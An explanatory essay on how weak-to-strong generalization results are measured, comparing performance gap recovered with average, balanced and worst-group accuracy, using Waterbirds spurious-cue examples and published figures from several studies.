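# Worst-group accuracy versus average accuracy as measures of weak-to-strong success

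## Weak supervisors, spurious cues and groups

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns a task from labels produced by a less capable one. AI safety researchers use it to study, at small scale, how people might supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. They usually summarize results with the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's best attainable score that training closes. These scores are normally average accuracies, the fraction of all test cases a model gets right. If the weak model's mistakes cluster on one rare kind of case, a strong model can copy all of them, improve everywhere else, and still have a high PGR. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever kind of case a model handles worst, would reveal this failure, but measuring it requires someone to define the kinds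 of case beforehand.

### Three models and one set of borrowed labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the setup that later studies build on, which uses three models. The *weak supervisor* is a small pretrained model that is fine-tuned (trained further) on correct answers to the task. The *strong student* is a larger pretrained model fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. The *ceiling model* is the same larger model fine-tuned on the correct answers instead, and its score shows roughly what the student could have reached under perfect supervision.

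The student trains on the supervisor's answers, called pseudolabels, instead of true labels. A model tends to give unrealistically good answers on examples it has already trained on, so the supervisor has to label new ones. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping related items, such as two questions about one passage, in the same half. They trained the supervisor on the first half and recorded its predictions on the second. These predictions were probabilities, so a pseudolabel could reflect some of the supervisor's uncertainty. For chess, they trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000, using the move the supervisor rated most likely as the pseudolabel. The researchers had true labels for all of this material, which they withheld from the student and used to train the ceiling model and to score the supervisor, student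 and ceiling model.

In one of their smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which correctly named the object in 56.6% of test photographs. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without any labels. Trained on 40,000 of AlexNet's pseudolabels, the student reached 64.2%, while the DINO ceiling was 74.9%. It gained 7.6 of the 18.3 points available, a PGR of about 42%. We can't tell from these figures which photographs the extra 7.6 points came from.

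Researchers built this setup because of how developers train AI systems today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's behavior and training reinforces what they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human rater could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Nobody can yet run the experiment with a model that is better than its human supervisors in every area, so the researchers use a weak model in place of the human and an ordinary strong model in place of the superhuman one. They can measure the results because true labels are available.

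The design has changed little since. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) likewise describes the weak model as a stand-in for humans. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of that study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a supervisor that is a chat model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, each with separate training data.

Burns and colleagues argue that a student can do better than the labels it learns from because a strong pretrained model may already represent the task well. The supervisor then only has to indicate which task is intended, and its labels can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm. But the student may instead learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect this danger to be greatest when the supervisor's errors are systematic and easy to learn. That seems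 right, because a student can learn the simple rule behind such errors, while scattered mistakes give it little to learn.

They also list two ways in which the stand-in probably makes the real problem look easier than it is. Future models will have trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting human judgments, including errors, whereas today's strong models have had no comparable practice at predicting the judgments of weak models. Many test tasks also resemble material that the strong model saw during pretraining, which could make its abilities artificially easy to draw out. The DINO experiment was meant to avoid this second problem, since DINO had never seen a classification label. The first point matters more here, because it suggests that current experiments understate how readily a student copies its supervisor's systematic errors.

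### Cues that go with the label but do not determine it

A common source of systematic, easily learned error is a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, collect examples from earlier work. Animal detectors rely on the snow or grass behind the animal. Medical models rely on the tag that a particular hospital puts on its radiographs instead of signs of disease. In a standard text task, where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the words "never" and "nothing" appear more often in contradictory pairs than in other pairs because of the habits of the people who wrote them. Wen and colleagues guarded against such a cue in their weak-to-strong data by balancing correct and incorrect solutions to coding problems at every level of difficulty. Otherwise,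 a model could have predicted the label from the difficulty alone.

In weak-to-strong training, a spurious cue can be present in the labeled data the supervisor learns from, and in the unlabeled data it then labels for the student. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study both cases in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* and find that the student's advantage tends to shrink as the two datasets differ more in their share of examples that go against the cue. They point out that skewed data is hard to avoid in specialized fields, where labels are scarce and a strong general model would be most useful. Medical records may overrepresent certain patients or imaging devices, legal datasets certain jurisdictions, and driving data certain weather.

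Much of the evidence on such cues comes from Waterbirds, an artificial image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, albatrosses and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or forest (bamboo or broadleaf). In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. The model's task is to name the type of bird, and in training it can usually get the answer right from the background, even though the background doesn't determine the type of bird.

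Bird type and background together define four *groups*, a group being the set of examples that share one combination of true label and spurious cue. The training split that Liu and colleagues report looks like this:

| Group | Images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
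| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| All images | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

*The Group Robustness is in the Details*, by LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, gives the same shares, rounded to 73, 22, 4 and 1 percent. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the *conflict groups*, where the cue points to the wrong label. Together they contain 240 images, or 5 percent of the set.

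The last column of the table follows from the counts. A classifier that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water gets all 1,057 waterbirds on water and all 3,498 landbirds on land right. That is 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95%, but it gets all 240 conflict images wrong. On data with this mix, a classifier can therefore average 95% without having learned anything about birds. Total failure on the smallest group, waterbirds on land, lowers the average by only 1.2 points.

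### Scoring each group separately

Splitting Waterbirds results this way goes back to Sagawa and colleagues, who formed the groups by crossing the true label with a suspected spurious cue. They tested large neural networks that could fit their training data perfectly, and reported both average and worst-group accuracy for every model. Earlier work had documented that accurate models could fail on particular populations, and Hu and colleagues in 2018 and Oren and colleagues in 2019 had already trained models to do well on the worst of several predefined groups.

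Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all training examples, gave 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds test images and 60.0% on the worst group. The network classified the training images perfectly in every group, including the conflict groups, so its errors appeared only on new images. In the test set, each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues computed the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, so 97.3% describes performance on data with the same group proportions as the training set.

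Sagawa and colleagues also stopped a network after a single pass through the data. It averaged 93.8% but scored 6.7% on its worst group. The background-only classifier in the table would get 95% and 0%. The network's scores are about what one would expect if it was relying on the background, though they don't prove that it was. The gap also appeared on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the cue was gender. Ordinary training averaged 94.8% there, with 41.1% on the worst group. Neither the pictures nor the network made a low worst-group score unavoidable. When they trained directly against the worst group's error, again stopping early, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 6.7% to 86.0%, and the average fell by less than a point.

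The gap between average and worst-group accuracy persists in recent papers, though its size depends heavily on the setup. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 91.6% average accuracy and 70.8% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds. The gap also remains with newer pretrained models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) lists 79.8% and 61.6% for a simple classifier on top of a model pretrained on images and text. Worst-group figures mean little without the details of the training behind them. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compares a worst-group accuracy of 51.0% from its own runs with a published 72.6% for nominally the same method, and attributes part of such differences to retraining only the last layer of the network and to using a different evaluation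 set.

These models all learned from true labels, and pseudolabels could make matters worse. Suppose a weak supervisor has learned only the background rule and labels the 4,795 Waterbirds training images for a student. Its pseudolabels are 95% correct, but it labels the 56 waterbirds on land "landbird" and the 184 landbirds on water "waterbird". Label and background then agree in every image, so the 240 images that contradicted the background rule under the true labels no longer do. Only the student's pretraining could still lead it to rely on the bird instead of the background.

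The closest measurement comes from ordinary training. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% when the training set contained no conflict images. The comparison is loose because the student in the example does see those images, but with the wrong labels, which should, if anything, hurt its performance more.

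Real supervisors are rarely so extreme. A more likely one makes scattered mistakes on ordinary images and consistent mistakes where the background misleads it. A student that is better at recognizing images can correct many of the scattered mistakes, and because ordinary images make up 95% of the data, its average accuracy rises above the supervisor's. On the other 5%, it may do no better than the supervisor, or even worse if it has learned the background rule more thoroughly. The average rises in either case, so we can't tell from it whether the student also surpasses its supervisor where the cue and the truth disagree.

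## Performance gap recovered and its reference points

Burns and colleagues calculate PGR from the test scores of the three models:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test cases right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 75%. The student has closed 15 of the 20 points between the other two, so PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 1 means the student scores as well as the same model trained on true labels, and a PGR of 0 means it scores only as well as its supervisor. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor, including its errors, gets 0. A student can also get 0 without imitating its supervisor, if it corrects some of the supervisor's errors and makes equally many new ones.

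PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, which here means below 60%. It exceeds 1 when the student beats the ceiling model. This can happen because the ceiling comes from one way of training on true labels, and another way of training may do better. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) describe such a case in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, using MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They gave their student, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, an extra stage of training that contrasted answers it was confident in with answers it judged wrong, many of them its supervisor's. It then scored higher on the two hardest levels than the same model trained on correct solutions.

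### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues measured PGR on three kinds of task, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute ranged over seven orders of magnitude. The first kind was 22 language datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions with both answers about equally common, so that guessing scores 50%. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even under very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

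The best-known result comes from training GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues summarize plain fine-tuning as recovering about half the gap, although the median for their smallest supervisor and largest student was nearer 25%. A modified training objective raised that median to nearly 80%. It replaces each pseudolabel with a mixture of the pseudolabel and the student's current answer rounded to yes or no. This lets the student keep a confident answer that contradicts its supervisor. Burns and colleagues place the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

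The pattern was different on chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Training through a chain of intermediate models, each labeling puzzles for the next, improved recovery considerably. The models had also seen chess games during pretraining, and some students of very weak supervisors ended up worse at the puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR does not include that comparison, so it can be positive even when training made the student worse.

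The third task was reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of two ChatGPT responses a human rater preferred. Of the three tasks, it is the closest to how developers align models in practice, and it had the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training the student to predict the text of the responses, without the raters' preferences, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. This step also improves a model trained on true labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra training before they recomputed PGR.

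Later work has confirmed the effect on language tasks and found its limits elsewhere. EleutherAI used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with eight billion, and found positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. Its researchers also tried changes to training, but none helped consistently. The objective that had greatly helped GPT-4 beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, which the researchers consider weak evidence that it helps. On MATH, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a student on all the solutions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. The student solved 10.0% of the problems and Gemma-2b solved 11.6%, for a PGR of about −26%.

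### What moves the ratio besides the student

PGR depends on the supervisor's score and the ceiling as well as the student's score, so students with very different accuracies can have similar PGRs. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter model under two different supervisors on SciQ, a set of science questions. The ceiling was 93.4% in both cases. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, at 64.7%, the student reached 77.9%. With a stronger supervisor, at 83.8%, it reached 88.1%. The PGRs are nearly equal, at 46% and 45%, although the first student got 22% of the questions wrong and the second got 12% wrong.

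The supervisor also affects the student's score. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the training objective and to the supervisor's accuracy and calibration (how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right). Differences in PGR across supervisors therefore reflect both the starting point and the quality of the teaching.

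The ceiling depends on choices unrelated to weak supervision, such as the ceiling model's training time and amount of data. In the example with scores of 60, 75 and 80, a better-trained ceiling model that reached 90% would cut PGR from 75% to 50% with the same student. Studies also define the ceiling differently. Burns and colleagues train the ceiling model on true labels for the examples the student sees. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, add the examples the supervisor learned from. A ceiling model may also rely on a spurious cue, which matters when we compute PGR group by group.

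PGR also depends on the metric used to calculate it. Burns and colleagues use accuracy. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It measures how well the model ranks cases, regardless of the threshold between yes and no. Suppose a supervisor, student and ceiling model have accuracies of 70%, 75% and 90%, and AUCs of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. PGR is 25% by accuracy and 67% by AUC, because the student ranks the cases well but its threshold is in the wrong place. Using the error rate instead of accuracy doesn't change PGR, since every difference in the formula changes sign. Squared error, which Dong and colleagues use for tasks with numerical answers, can give a different value because it isn't a rescaling of accuracy.

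PGR also depends on which problems are in the test set. Yang and colleagues' student scored above the ceiling on the hardest MATH problems, so a test of only those problems would give a PGR above 1. Their published scores for the whole test, which has problems from all five difficulty levels, imply a PGR below 1.

### Small gaps and negative gaps

All of these influences grow as the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks, because the formula divides by that gap. A one-point error in the student's score shifts PGR by one point divided by the gap. The table shows this for a student that has recovered half of the gap, starting from a supervisor at 60%.

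| Ceiling score | Gap | True PGR | PGR if the student's score is one point too low | PGR if it is one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 65% | 5 points | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 61% | 1 point | 50% | −50% | 150% |

Errors in the other two scores add to this. The last row is realistic. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) had Mistral-7B supervise Llama3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The supervisor solved 11.6% of them, the ceiling model 12.6% and the student 9.2%. The student scored 2.4 points below its supervisor, and its PGR was −243%. GSM8K's standard test has 1,319 problems. On a test of that size, the one-point gap amounts to about 13 problems, and the standard error of a score near 12% is about 0.9 points, so the gap is hardly larger than the standard error of either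 score that defines it. The student's decline may well be real, but the size of the −243% figure mostly reflects how small the gap was.

If the supervisor beats the ceiling model, the denominator of PGR is negative, so worse students get higher scores. This happened to Guo and Yang on Hellaswag, a test of commonsense inference, where the Mistral-7B supervisor scored 89.4% and the Llama3-8B ceiling 89.1%. A student trained on all the pseudolabels scored 86.6%, while one trained only on questions that the supervisor had answered consistently across variations of the prompt scored 90.0%. Their PGRs would be about 9 and −2, respectively. Guo and Yang call the metric invalid in such cases and leave those entries blank.

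### Plain accuracy and the outperforming ratio

Yang and colleagues stopped using PGR as their main measure. They had three weak models supervise the same student on GSM8K, first with all the pseudolabels and then with only those for questions where the supervisor and the untrained student gave the same answer.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, all pseudolabels | PGR | Student, filtered questions | PGR |
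|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 60.1% | 75.7% |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8% | 42.4% | 22.5% | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5% | 61.3% | 14.6% | 68.4% | 71.4% |

The student's accuracy rises with the supervisor's in both columns, but PGR rises and then falls. Mistral-7b produces the best student but has the lowest PGR on the filtered questions. Yang and colleagues write that these variations "do not provide meaningful insights", and they report test accuracy in the body of their paper instead.

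The complaint is fair if the question is which supervisor to use, but accuracy alone has a worse defect because it includes whatever the supervisor could already do. In the experiments of Lang and colleagues, a student scored 80.9% on the reading-comprehension set BoolQ, compared with 77.9% on SciQ with GPT-2 as supervisor. But the BoolQ supervisor had already scored 78.9%, so the student added only 2 of the 11 points available, while on SciQ it added 13 of 29. PGR distinguishes what the supervision achieved from what the strong model could have achieved, which no single accuracy figure does. This was useful in the reward-modeling experiment, where the extra preparation improved every version of the strong model, and only the comparison with an equally prepared ceiling model could show that weak supervision had also become more effective.

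PGR doesn't compare the student with a practical alternative, which is to train the strong model directly on the true labels used to train the weak supervisor. Dong and colleagues make this comparison with the *outperforming ratio*, which divides the error of a strong model trained on those few true labels by the error of the weak-to-strong student. A ratio above 1 means the student did better than the directly trained model. For example, if the supervisor has an error of 30%, the student 16% and the ceiling model 10%, PGR is 70% regardless of how well direct training works. The outperforming ratio is 1.25 if direct training gives an error of 20%, but 0.75 if it gives 12%, in which case direct training would have been the better choice. In a simulation where the weak and strong models relied on largely the same features, Dong and colleagues found that the student beat its supervisor but did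 worse than the directly trained model.

Dong and colleagues also show that both ratios can move in the opposite direction from the student's performance. In an experiment where models estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, the student's error fell steadily as the number of true labels grew. Both ratios fell too, because direct training and the ceiling model improved faster. Adding random noise to the training labels raised both ratios. They attribute the rise to the student's ability to average out noise that its supervisor has absorbed, which gives it more to gain when the labels are bad.

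Computing the outperforming ratio requires one more training run in experiments, where true labels are available by design. Neither the ratio nor PGR could be computed for tasks that no human can check, because the ratio and PGR's ceiling both require true labels. Both measures also use average error, so neither shows which cases the student gets wrong.

### Averaging PGR over tasks

Researchers rarely stop at one task, and a PGR for a whole benchmark suite is an average of ratios that themselves rest on averages. Burns and colleagues report the median over their 22 language datasets, which protects the figure from one extreme value. It also hides tasks on which the student fails. The choice of average can even decide whether a result looks like a success. When Guo and Yang had Llama2-7B supervise the larger Llama2-13B, plain fine-tuning gave these results:

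| Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellaswag (commonsense) | 80.1% | 81.2% | 85.5% | 21% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 40.4% | 44.4% | 50.9% | 39% |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 79.0% | 67.2% | 84.2% | −225% |
| GSM8K (math) | 5.8% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 24% |

The median PGR is 22%, a modest success, but the mean is −35%. Computing a single PGR from the averaged scores gives −28%. The median hides a loss of almost 12 points on moral judgments, while the mean exaggerates it because PGR divides the loss by the gap on ETHICS, which was only about 5 points. The median hides the failed task much as average accuracy hides a small failing group, and each task's PGR has already been averaged over its groups.

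An average PGR can leave out some tasks. EleutherAI left out four datasets on which all three models were nearly perfect, which does little harm because there was nothing to recover. Leaving out cases where the supervisor beats the ceiling is riskier. When Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B on ETHICS, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling model 86.5%, so Guo and Yang could not give a PGR. The student trained on all the pseudolabels scored 66.9%, 22.5 points below its supervisor. Any average of their PGRs omits this drop, the largest that plain fine-tuning caused in any of their 16 combinations of models and dataset.

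## Average, balanced and worst-group accuracy

Dividing a test set into groups gives a model one accuracy per group. Researchers combine these accuracies in several ways, and the results for the same model can differ by more than thirty percentage points.

### Five summaries of one model

Suppose a bird classifier faces 10,000 test images with the same group shares as the Waterbirds training set. These results are invented:

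| Group | Share of test mix (p) | Images | Correct | Accuracy (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 2,200 | 1,980 | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land (conflict) | 1.2% | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| Landbirds on water (conflict) | 3.8% | 380 | 228 | 60% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 7,300 | 7,154 | 98% |

Write a_g for the accuracy on group g, p_g for that group's share of the test mix and m for the number of groups. The five measures are then:

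| Measure | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Σ p_g a_g | 9,458 / 10,000 | 94.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | (1/m) Σ a_g | (90 + 80 + 60 + 98) / 4 | 82.0% |
| Pooled conflict accuracy | Σ p_g a_g / Σ p_g, over conflict groups only | (96 + 228) / 500 | 64.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | min a_g | lowest of 90, 80, 60, 98 | 60% |
| Gap between best and worst group | max a_g − min a_g | 98 − 60 | 38 points |

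The names of these measures vary from paper to paper. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, call balanced accuracy "unbiased accuracy", while Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, call it "adjusted accuracy". Seo and Han, however, use "adjusted average accuracy" for Waterbirds results weighted by each group's share of the training set. For the classifier above, "adjusted" could mean 82.0% or 94.6%. The two figures are equal only if all groups are the same size or the model does equally well on the larger and smaller ones.

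"Average accuracy" is also ambiguous. In their weak-to-strong study, Liu and colleagues use the term for accuracy on a test mix in which half the cases are from the minority group. The background-only classifier, which averages 95% on the Waterbirds training mix, would average 50% on theirs. Their average is therefore much more sensitive to failures on conflict cases than the average used to calculate a typical PGR.

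Balancing over classes differs from balancing over groups, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports both. The classifier above correctly labels 89.5% of waterbirds and 96.1% of landbirds, so its class-balanced accuracy is 92.8%. This is close to its average accuracy because conflict images are also rare within each class.

Some researchers also balance the classes within each group before they find the worst group. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) does this for toxicity detection, where a model could otherwise raise its lowest score by answering "toxic" more often. If the groups were the two backgrounds, this method would give the bird classifier 75% on water and 89% on land, so its worst-group accuracy would be 75% instead of 60%.

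### Which group is the worst

The worst group need not be the smallest, because a model can be bad at one kind of material whether or not that material is rare. In the example, the worst group is landbirds on water, which has three times as many images as waterbirds on land. Marchenko and Somov tested toxicity detection in six languages, with the same number of examples in each, and their model did worst on Amharic.

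The worst group also doesn't have to be a conflict group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyzes a simplified classifier whose training data contains no conflict cases. The classifier does worst on the conflict groups if it follows the spurious cue, and on the groups where the cue is right if it leans against the cue. Ordinary training typically leads the classifier to follow the cue, but a correction that overshoots could make it lean against the cue.

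Pooled conflict accuracy can hide low accuracy on the worst group even when that group is a conflict group. If the two conflict groups in the example swapped accuracies, waterbirds on land would score 60% and landbirds on water 80%. Worst-group accuracy would still be 60%, but pooled conflict accuracy would rise from 64.8% to 75.2%, because landbirds on water make up 76% of the conflict images.

The worst group can also change between two models, which makes gains harder to interpret. One of Marchenko and Somov's prompts raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points, from 72.1% to 78.2%. German then became the worst language, at about 74.5%, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Worst-group accuracy can never rise by more than the gain on the group that was worst at the start.

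The gap between the best and worst group has a more basic flaw, because a gap of zero can mean that the classifier does equally badly on every group. A classifier that scored 60% on all four groups would have no gap, but would be no better than the example classifier on any group and worse on three. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call it *levelling down* when developers achieve equality by making better-off groups worse off without helping anyone else.

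Levelling down happens in practice. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested a method that sets separate decision thresholds for each demographic group to equalize error rates. On prediction tasks built from US census survey data, the method lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a medical example in which treating equal shares of two patient groups could leave both worse off. Judging by the worst-off group would avoid that outcome. But worst-group accuracy does not penalize every kind of levelling down, since the classifier with 60% accuracy in every group scores the same on this measure as the example classifier.

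### A lower bound for any mix of groups

The main argument for worst-group accuracy is that it limits how badly a model can do when the mix of groups changes. Let q_g be the new shares, which are not negative and sum to 1. The model's accuracy on the new mix is

Σ q_g a_g ≥ Σ q_g (min a) = min a.

The inequality holds because no group's accuracy is below the minimum, and the equality holds because the shares sum to 1. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) gives this lower bound as the reason to optimize worst-group accuracy. No higher bound holds for every mix, because average accuracy equals worst-group accuracy when the mix is made up entirely of the worst group. The example classifier can therefore average anything from 60% to 98%, depending on the mix.

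The proof requires each a_g to stay the same, so the distribution of cases inside each group must not change. If the new photographs of landbirds on water were taken at night, or showed species missing from the test set, accuracy on that group could fall below 60% and the bound would fail. The bound also doesn't cover cases that belong to none of the tested groups, and it applies to the true group accuracies, which a finite test only estimates.

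### The case for each measure

Average accuracy is the right measure when the test mix matches the cases the model will handle and every error does equal harm. It then determines the expected error rate in use, so choosing the model with the highest average minimizes total harm. It also counts a mistake the same whether the case belongs to a large group or a small one. Under these conditions, a developer who favored worst-group accuracy could end up with more mistakes overall.

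Either condition can fail. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers patients grouped by which medical tests they have had. The size of each group depends on which tests doctors ordered when the data was collected, and doctors may order different tests later. The problem is harder in weak-to-strong training, because nobody can count how often a cue misleads the supervisor on tasks that nobody can check.

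Errors can do more harm in one group than in another, even if the groups' proportions never change. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people. A program that always answers "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate but useless to every patient who has the disease. Its worst-group accuracy is 0% when patients are grouped by diagnosis.

A reasonable objection to worst-group accuracy is that its lower bound is reached when all the cases come from one group, and few people expect to deploy a bird classifier where every bird is on the wrong background. Sagawa and colleagues warn that guarding against too broad a range of test conditions leads to overly pessimistic models that prepare for implausible ones. They restrict the range to mixtures of known groups, but it still includes extreme mixtures. Someone who knows that conflict cases will stay below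 20% could use the lowest average accuracy among mixtures within that limit.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group. A developer could then choose the model with the highest average accuracy among those that meet the minimum. This avoids lowering accuracy on other groups to improve one that already does well enough, but someone has to decide where to set the minimum.

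### Protecting one case in a thousand

Whether a new training method is an improvement can depend heavily on how harmful each kind of error is. As an extreme example, suppose a model reviews code changes, and 0.1% of them are harmful changes that look routine. The model classifies 40% of these harmful changes and 95% of all other changes correctly. A new training method raises accuracy on the harmful changes to 90% but lowers accuracy on the others to 93%. Worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 90%, while average accuracy falls from 94.9% to 93.0%.

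Over a million changes, the new method gets 500 more of the rare cases right and 19,980 more of the others wrong. It is worthwhile only if a mistake on a rare case is at least 40 times as bad as any other mistake. If an ordinary mistake takes a programmer ten minutes to recheck, a mistake on a rare case would have to be as bad as losing a little under seven hours of the programmer's time. A harmful change that slips through could easily be worse than that, so worst-group accuracy leads to the better choice here.

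Suppose the numbers are the same but the model sorts holiday photographs of birds, so all mistakes are equally minor. The old method is then clearly better, and average accuracy leads to the right choice. The new method would be better only if the rare group grew from 0.1% to more than about 3.8% of cases.

Each measure favors the same method in both situations because neither accounts for how much harm an error does. Worst-group accuracy would even favor a method that raised the rare group from 40% to 41% with the same two-point drop in the common group, which means 10 fewer errors in the rare group and 19,980 more in the common one. If c_g is the harm from an error in group g, the quantity to minimize is the expected harm, Σ p_g c_g (1 − a_g). Average accuracy is enough when the harms are equal and the shares are known. When people can't agree on the harms or predict the shares, they need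 to see each group's accuracy.

### How often the two measures conflict

The two-point loss in average accuracy is an assumption, and in experiments there is sometimes no loss. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study the frontier of models that can't be made fairer without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming less fair. The same idea applies to worst-group and average accuracy. The trade-off is unavoidable only for models on the frontier, and any other model can improve on both measures.

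Some recent experiments find that raising worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) compares its method with group DRO, which trains a model to minimize the worst group's error, on a dataset of toxic online comments. The new method's worst-group accuracy was 6 points higher than group DRO's, and its average accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Almost all the evidence on this tradeoff comes from models trained on true labels, so it could be different for a student trained on pseudolabels.

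In other experiments, worst-group accuracy rose with little or no loss of average accuracy. *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) uses COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Training only for the worse-off group gave the highest worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy. A less extreme setting came close to that worst-group accuracy and had higher average accuracy than ordinary training. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), an existing method called LfF improved both measures on Waterbirds. LfF gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased second model.

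The same method had a clear drawback when Seo and Han tested it on CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs. The table compares these results with three from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Source | Data | Change in training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* | Online comments | Group DRO to new method | 42.5% → 48.5% | 85.6% → 82.9% |
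| *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement* | Waterbirds | Ordinary to LfF | 64.9% → 79.1% | 90.7% → 91.9% |
| Seo and Han | CelebA | Ordinary to LfF | 34.5% → 55.6% | 95.5% → 92.4% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | CelebA | Ordinary to group DRO, both stopped early | 25.0% → 88.3% | 94.6% → 91.8% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Sentence pairs | Ordinary to group DRO, both stopped early | 66.0% → 77.7% | 82.8% → 81.4% |
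| Sagawa and colleagues | Waterbirds | Ordinary to group DRO, both with a strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% → 84.6% | 95.7% → 96.6% |

In these comparisons, average accuracy never falls by more than about three points, even when worst-group accuracy rises by more than sixty. The size of the drop also has little relation to the size of the gain. LfF on CelebA lowered average accuracy slightly more than group DRO did, but improved worst-group accuracy by only a third as much.

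Part of the loss in average accuracy can come from the method used to protect the worst group rather than from the protection itself. Seo and Han compared two ways of giving the Waterbirds groups equal influence in training: giving more weight to images from small groups, and discarding about 95% of the training images to make the groups equal in size. Worst-group accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.1% with reweighting and 86.5% with discarding, but average accuracy was 95.1% with reweighting and 87.3% with discarding.

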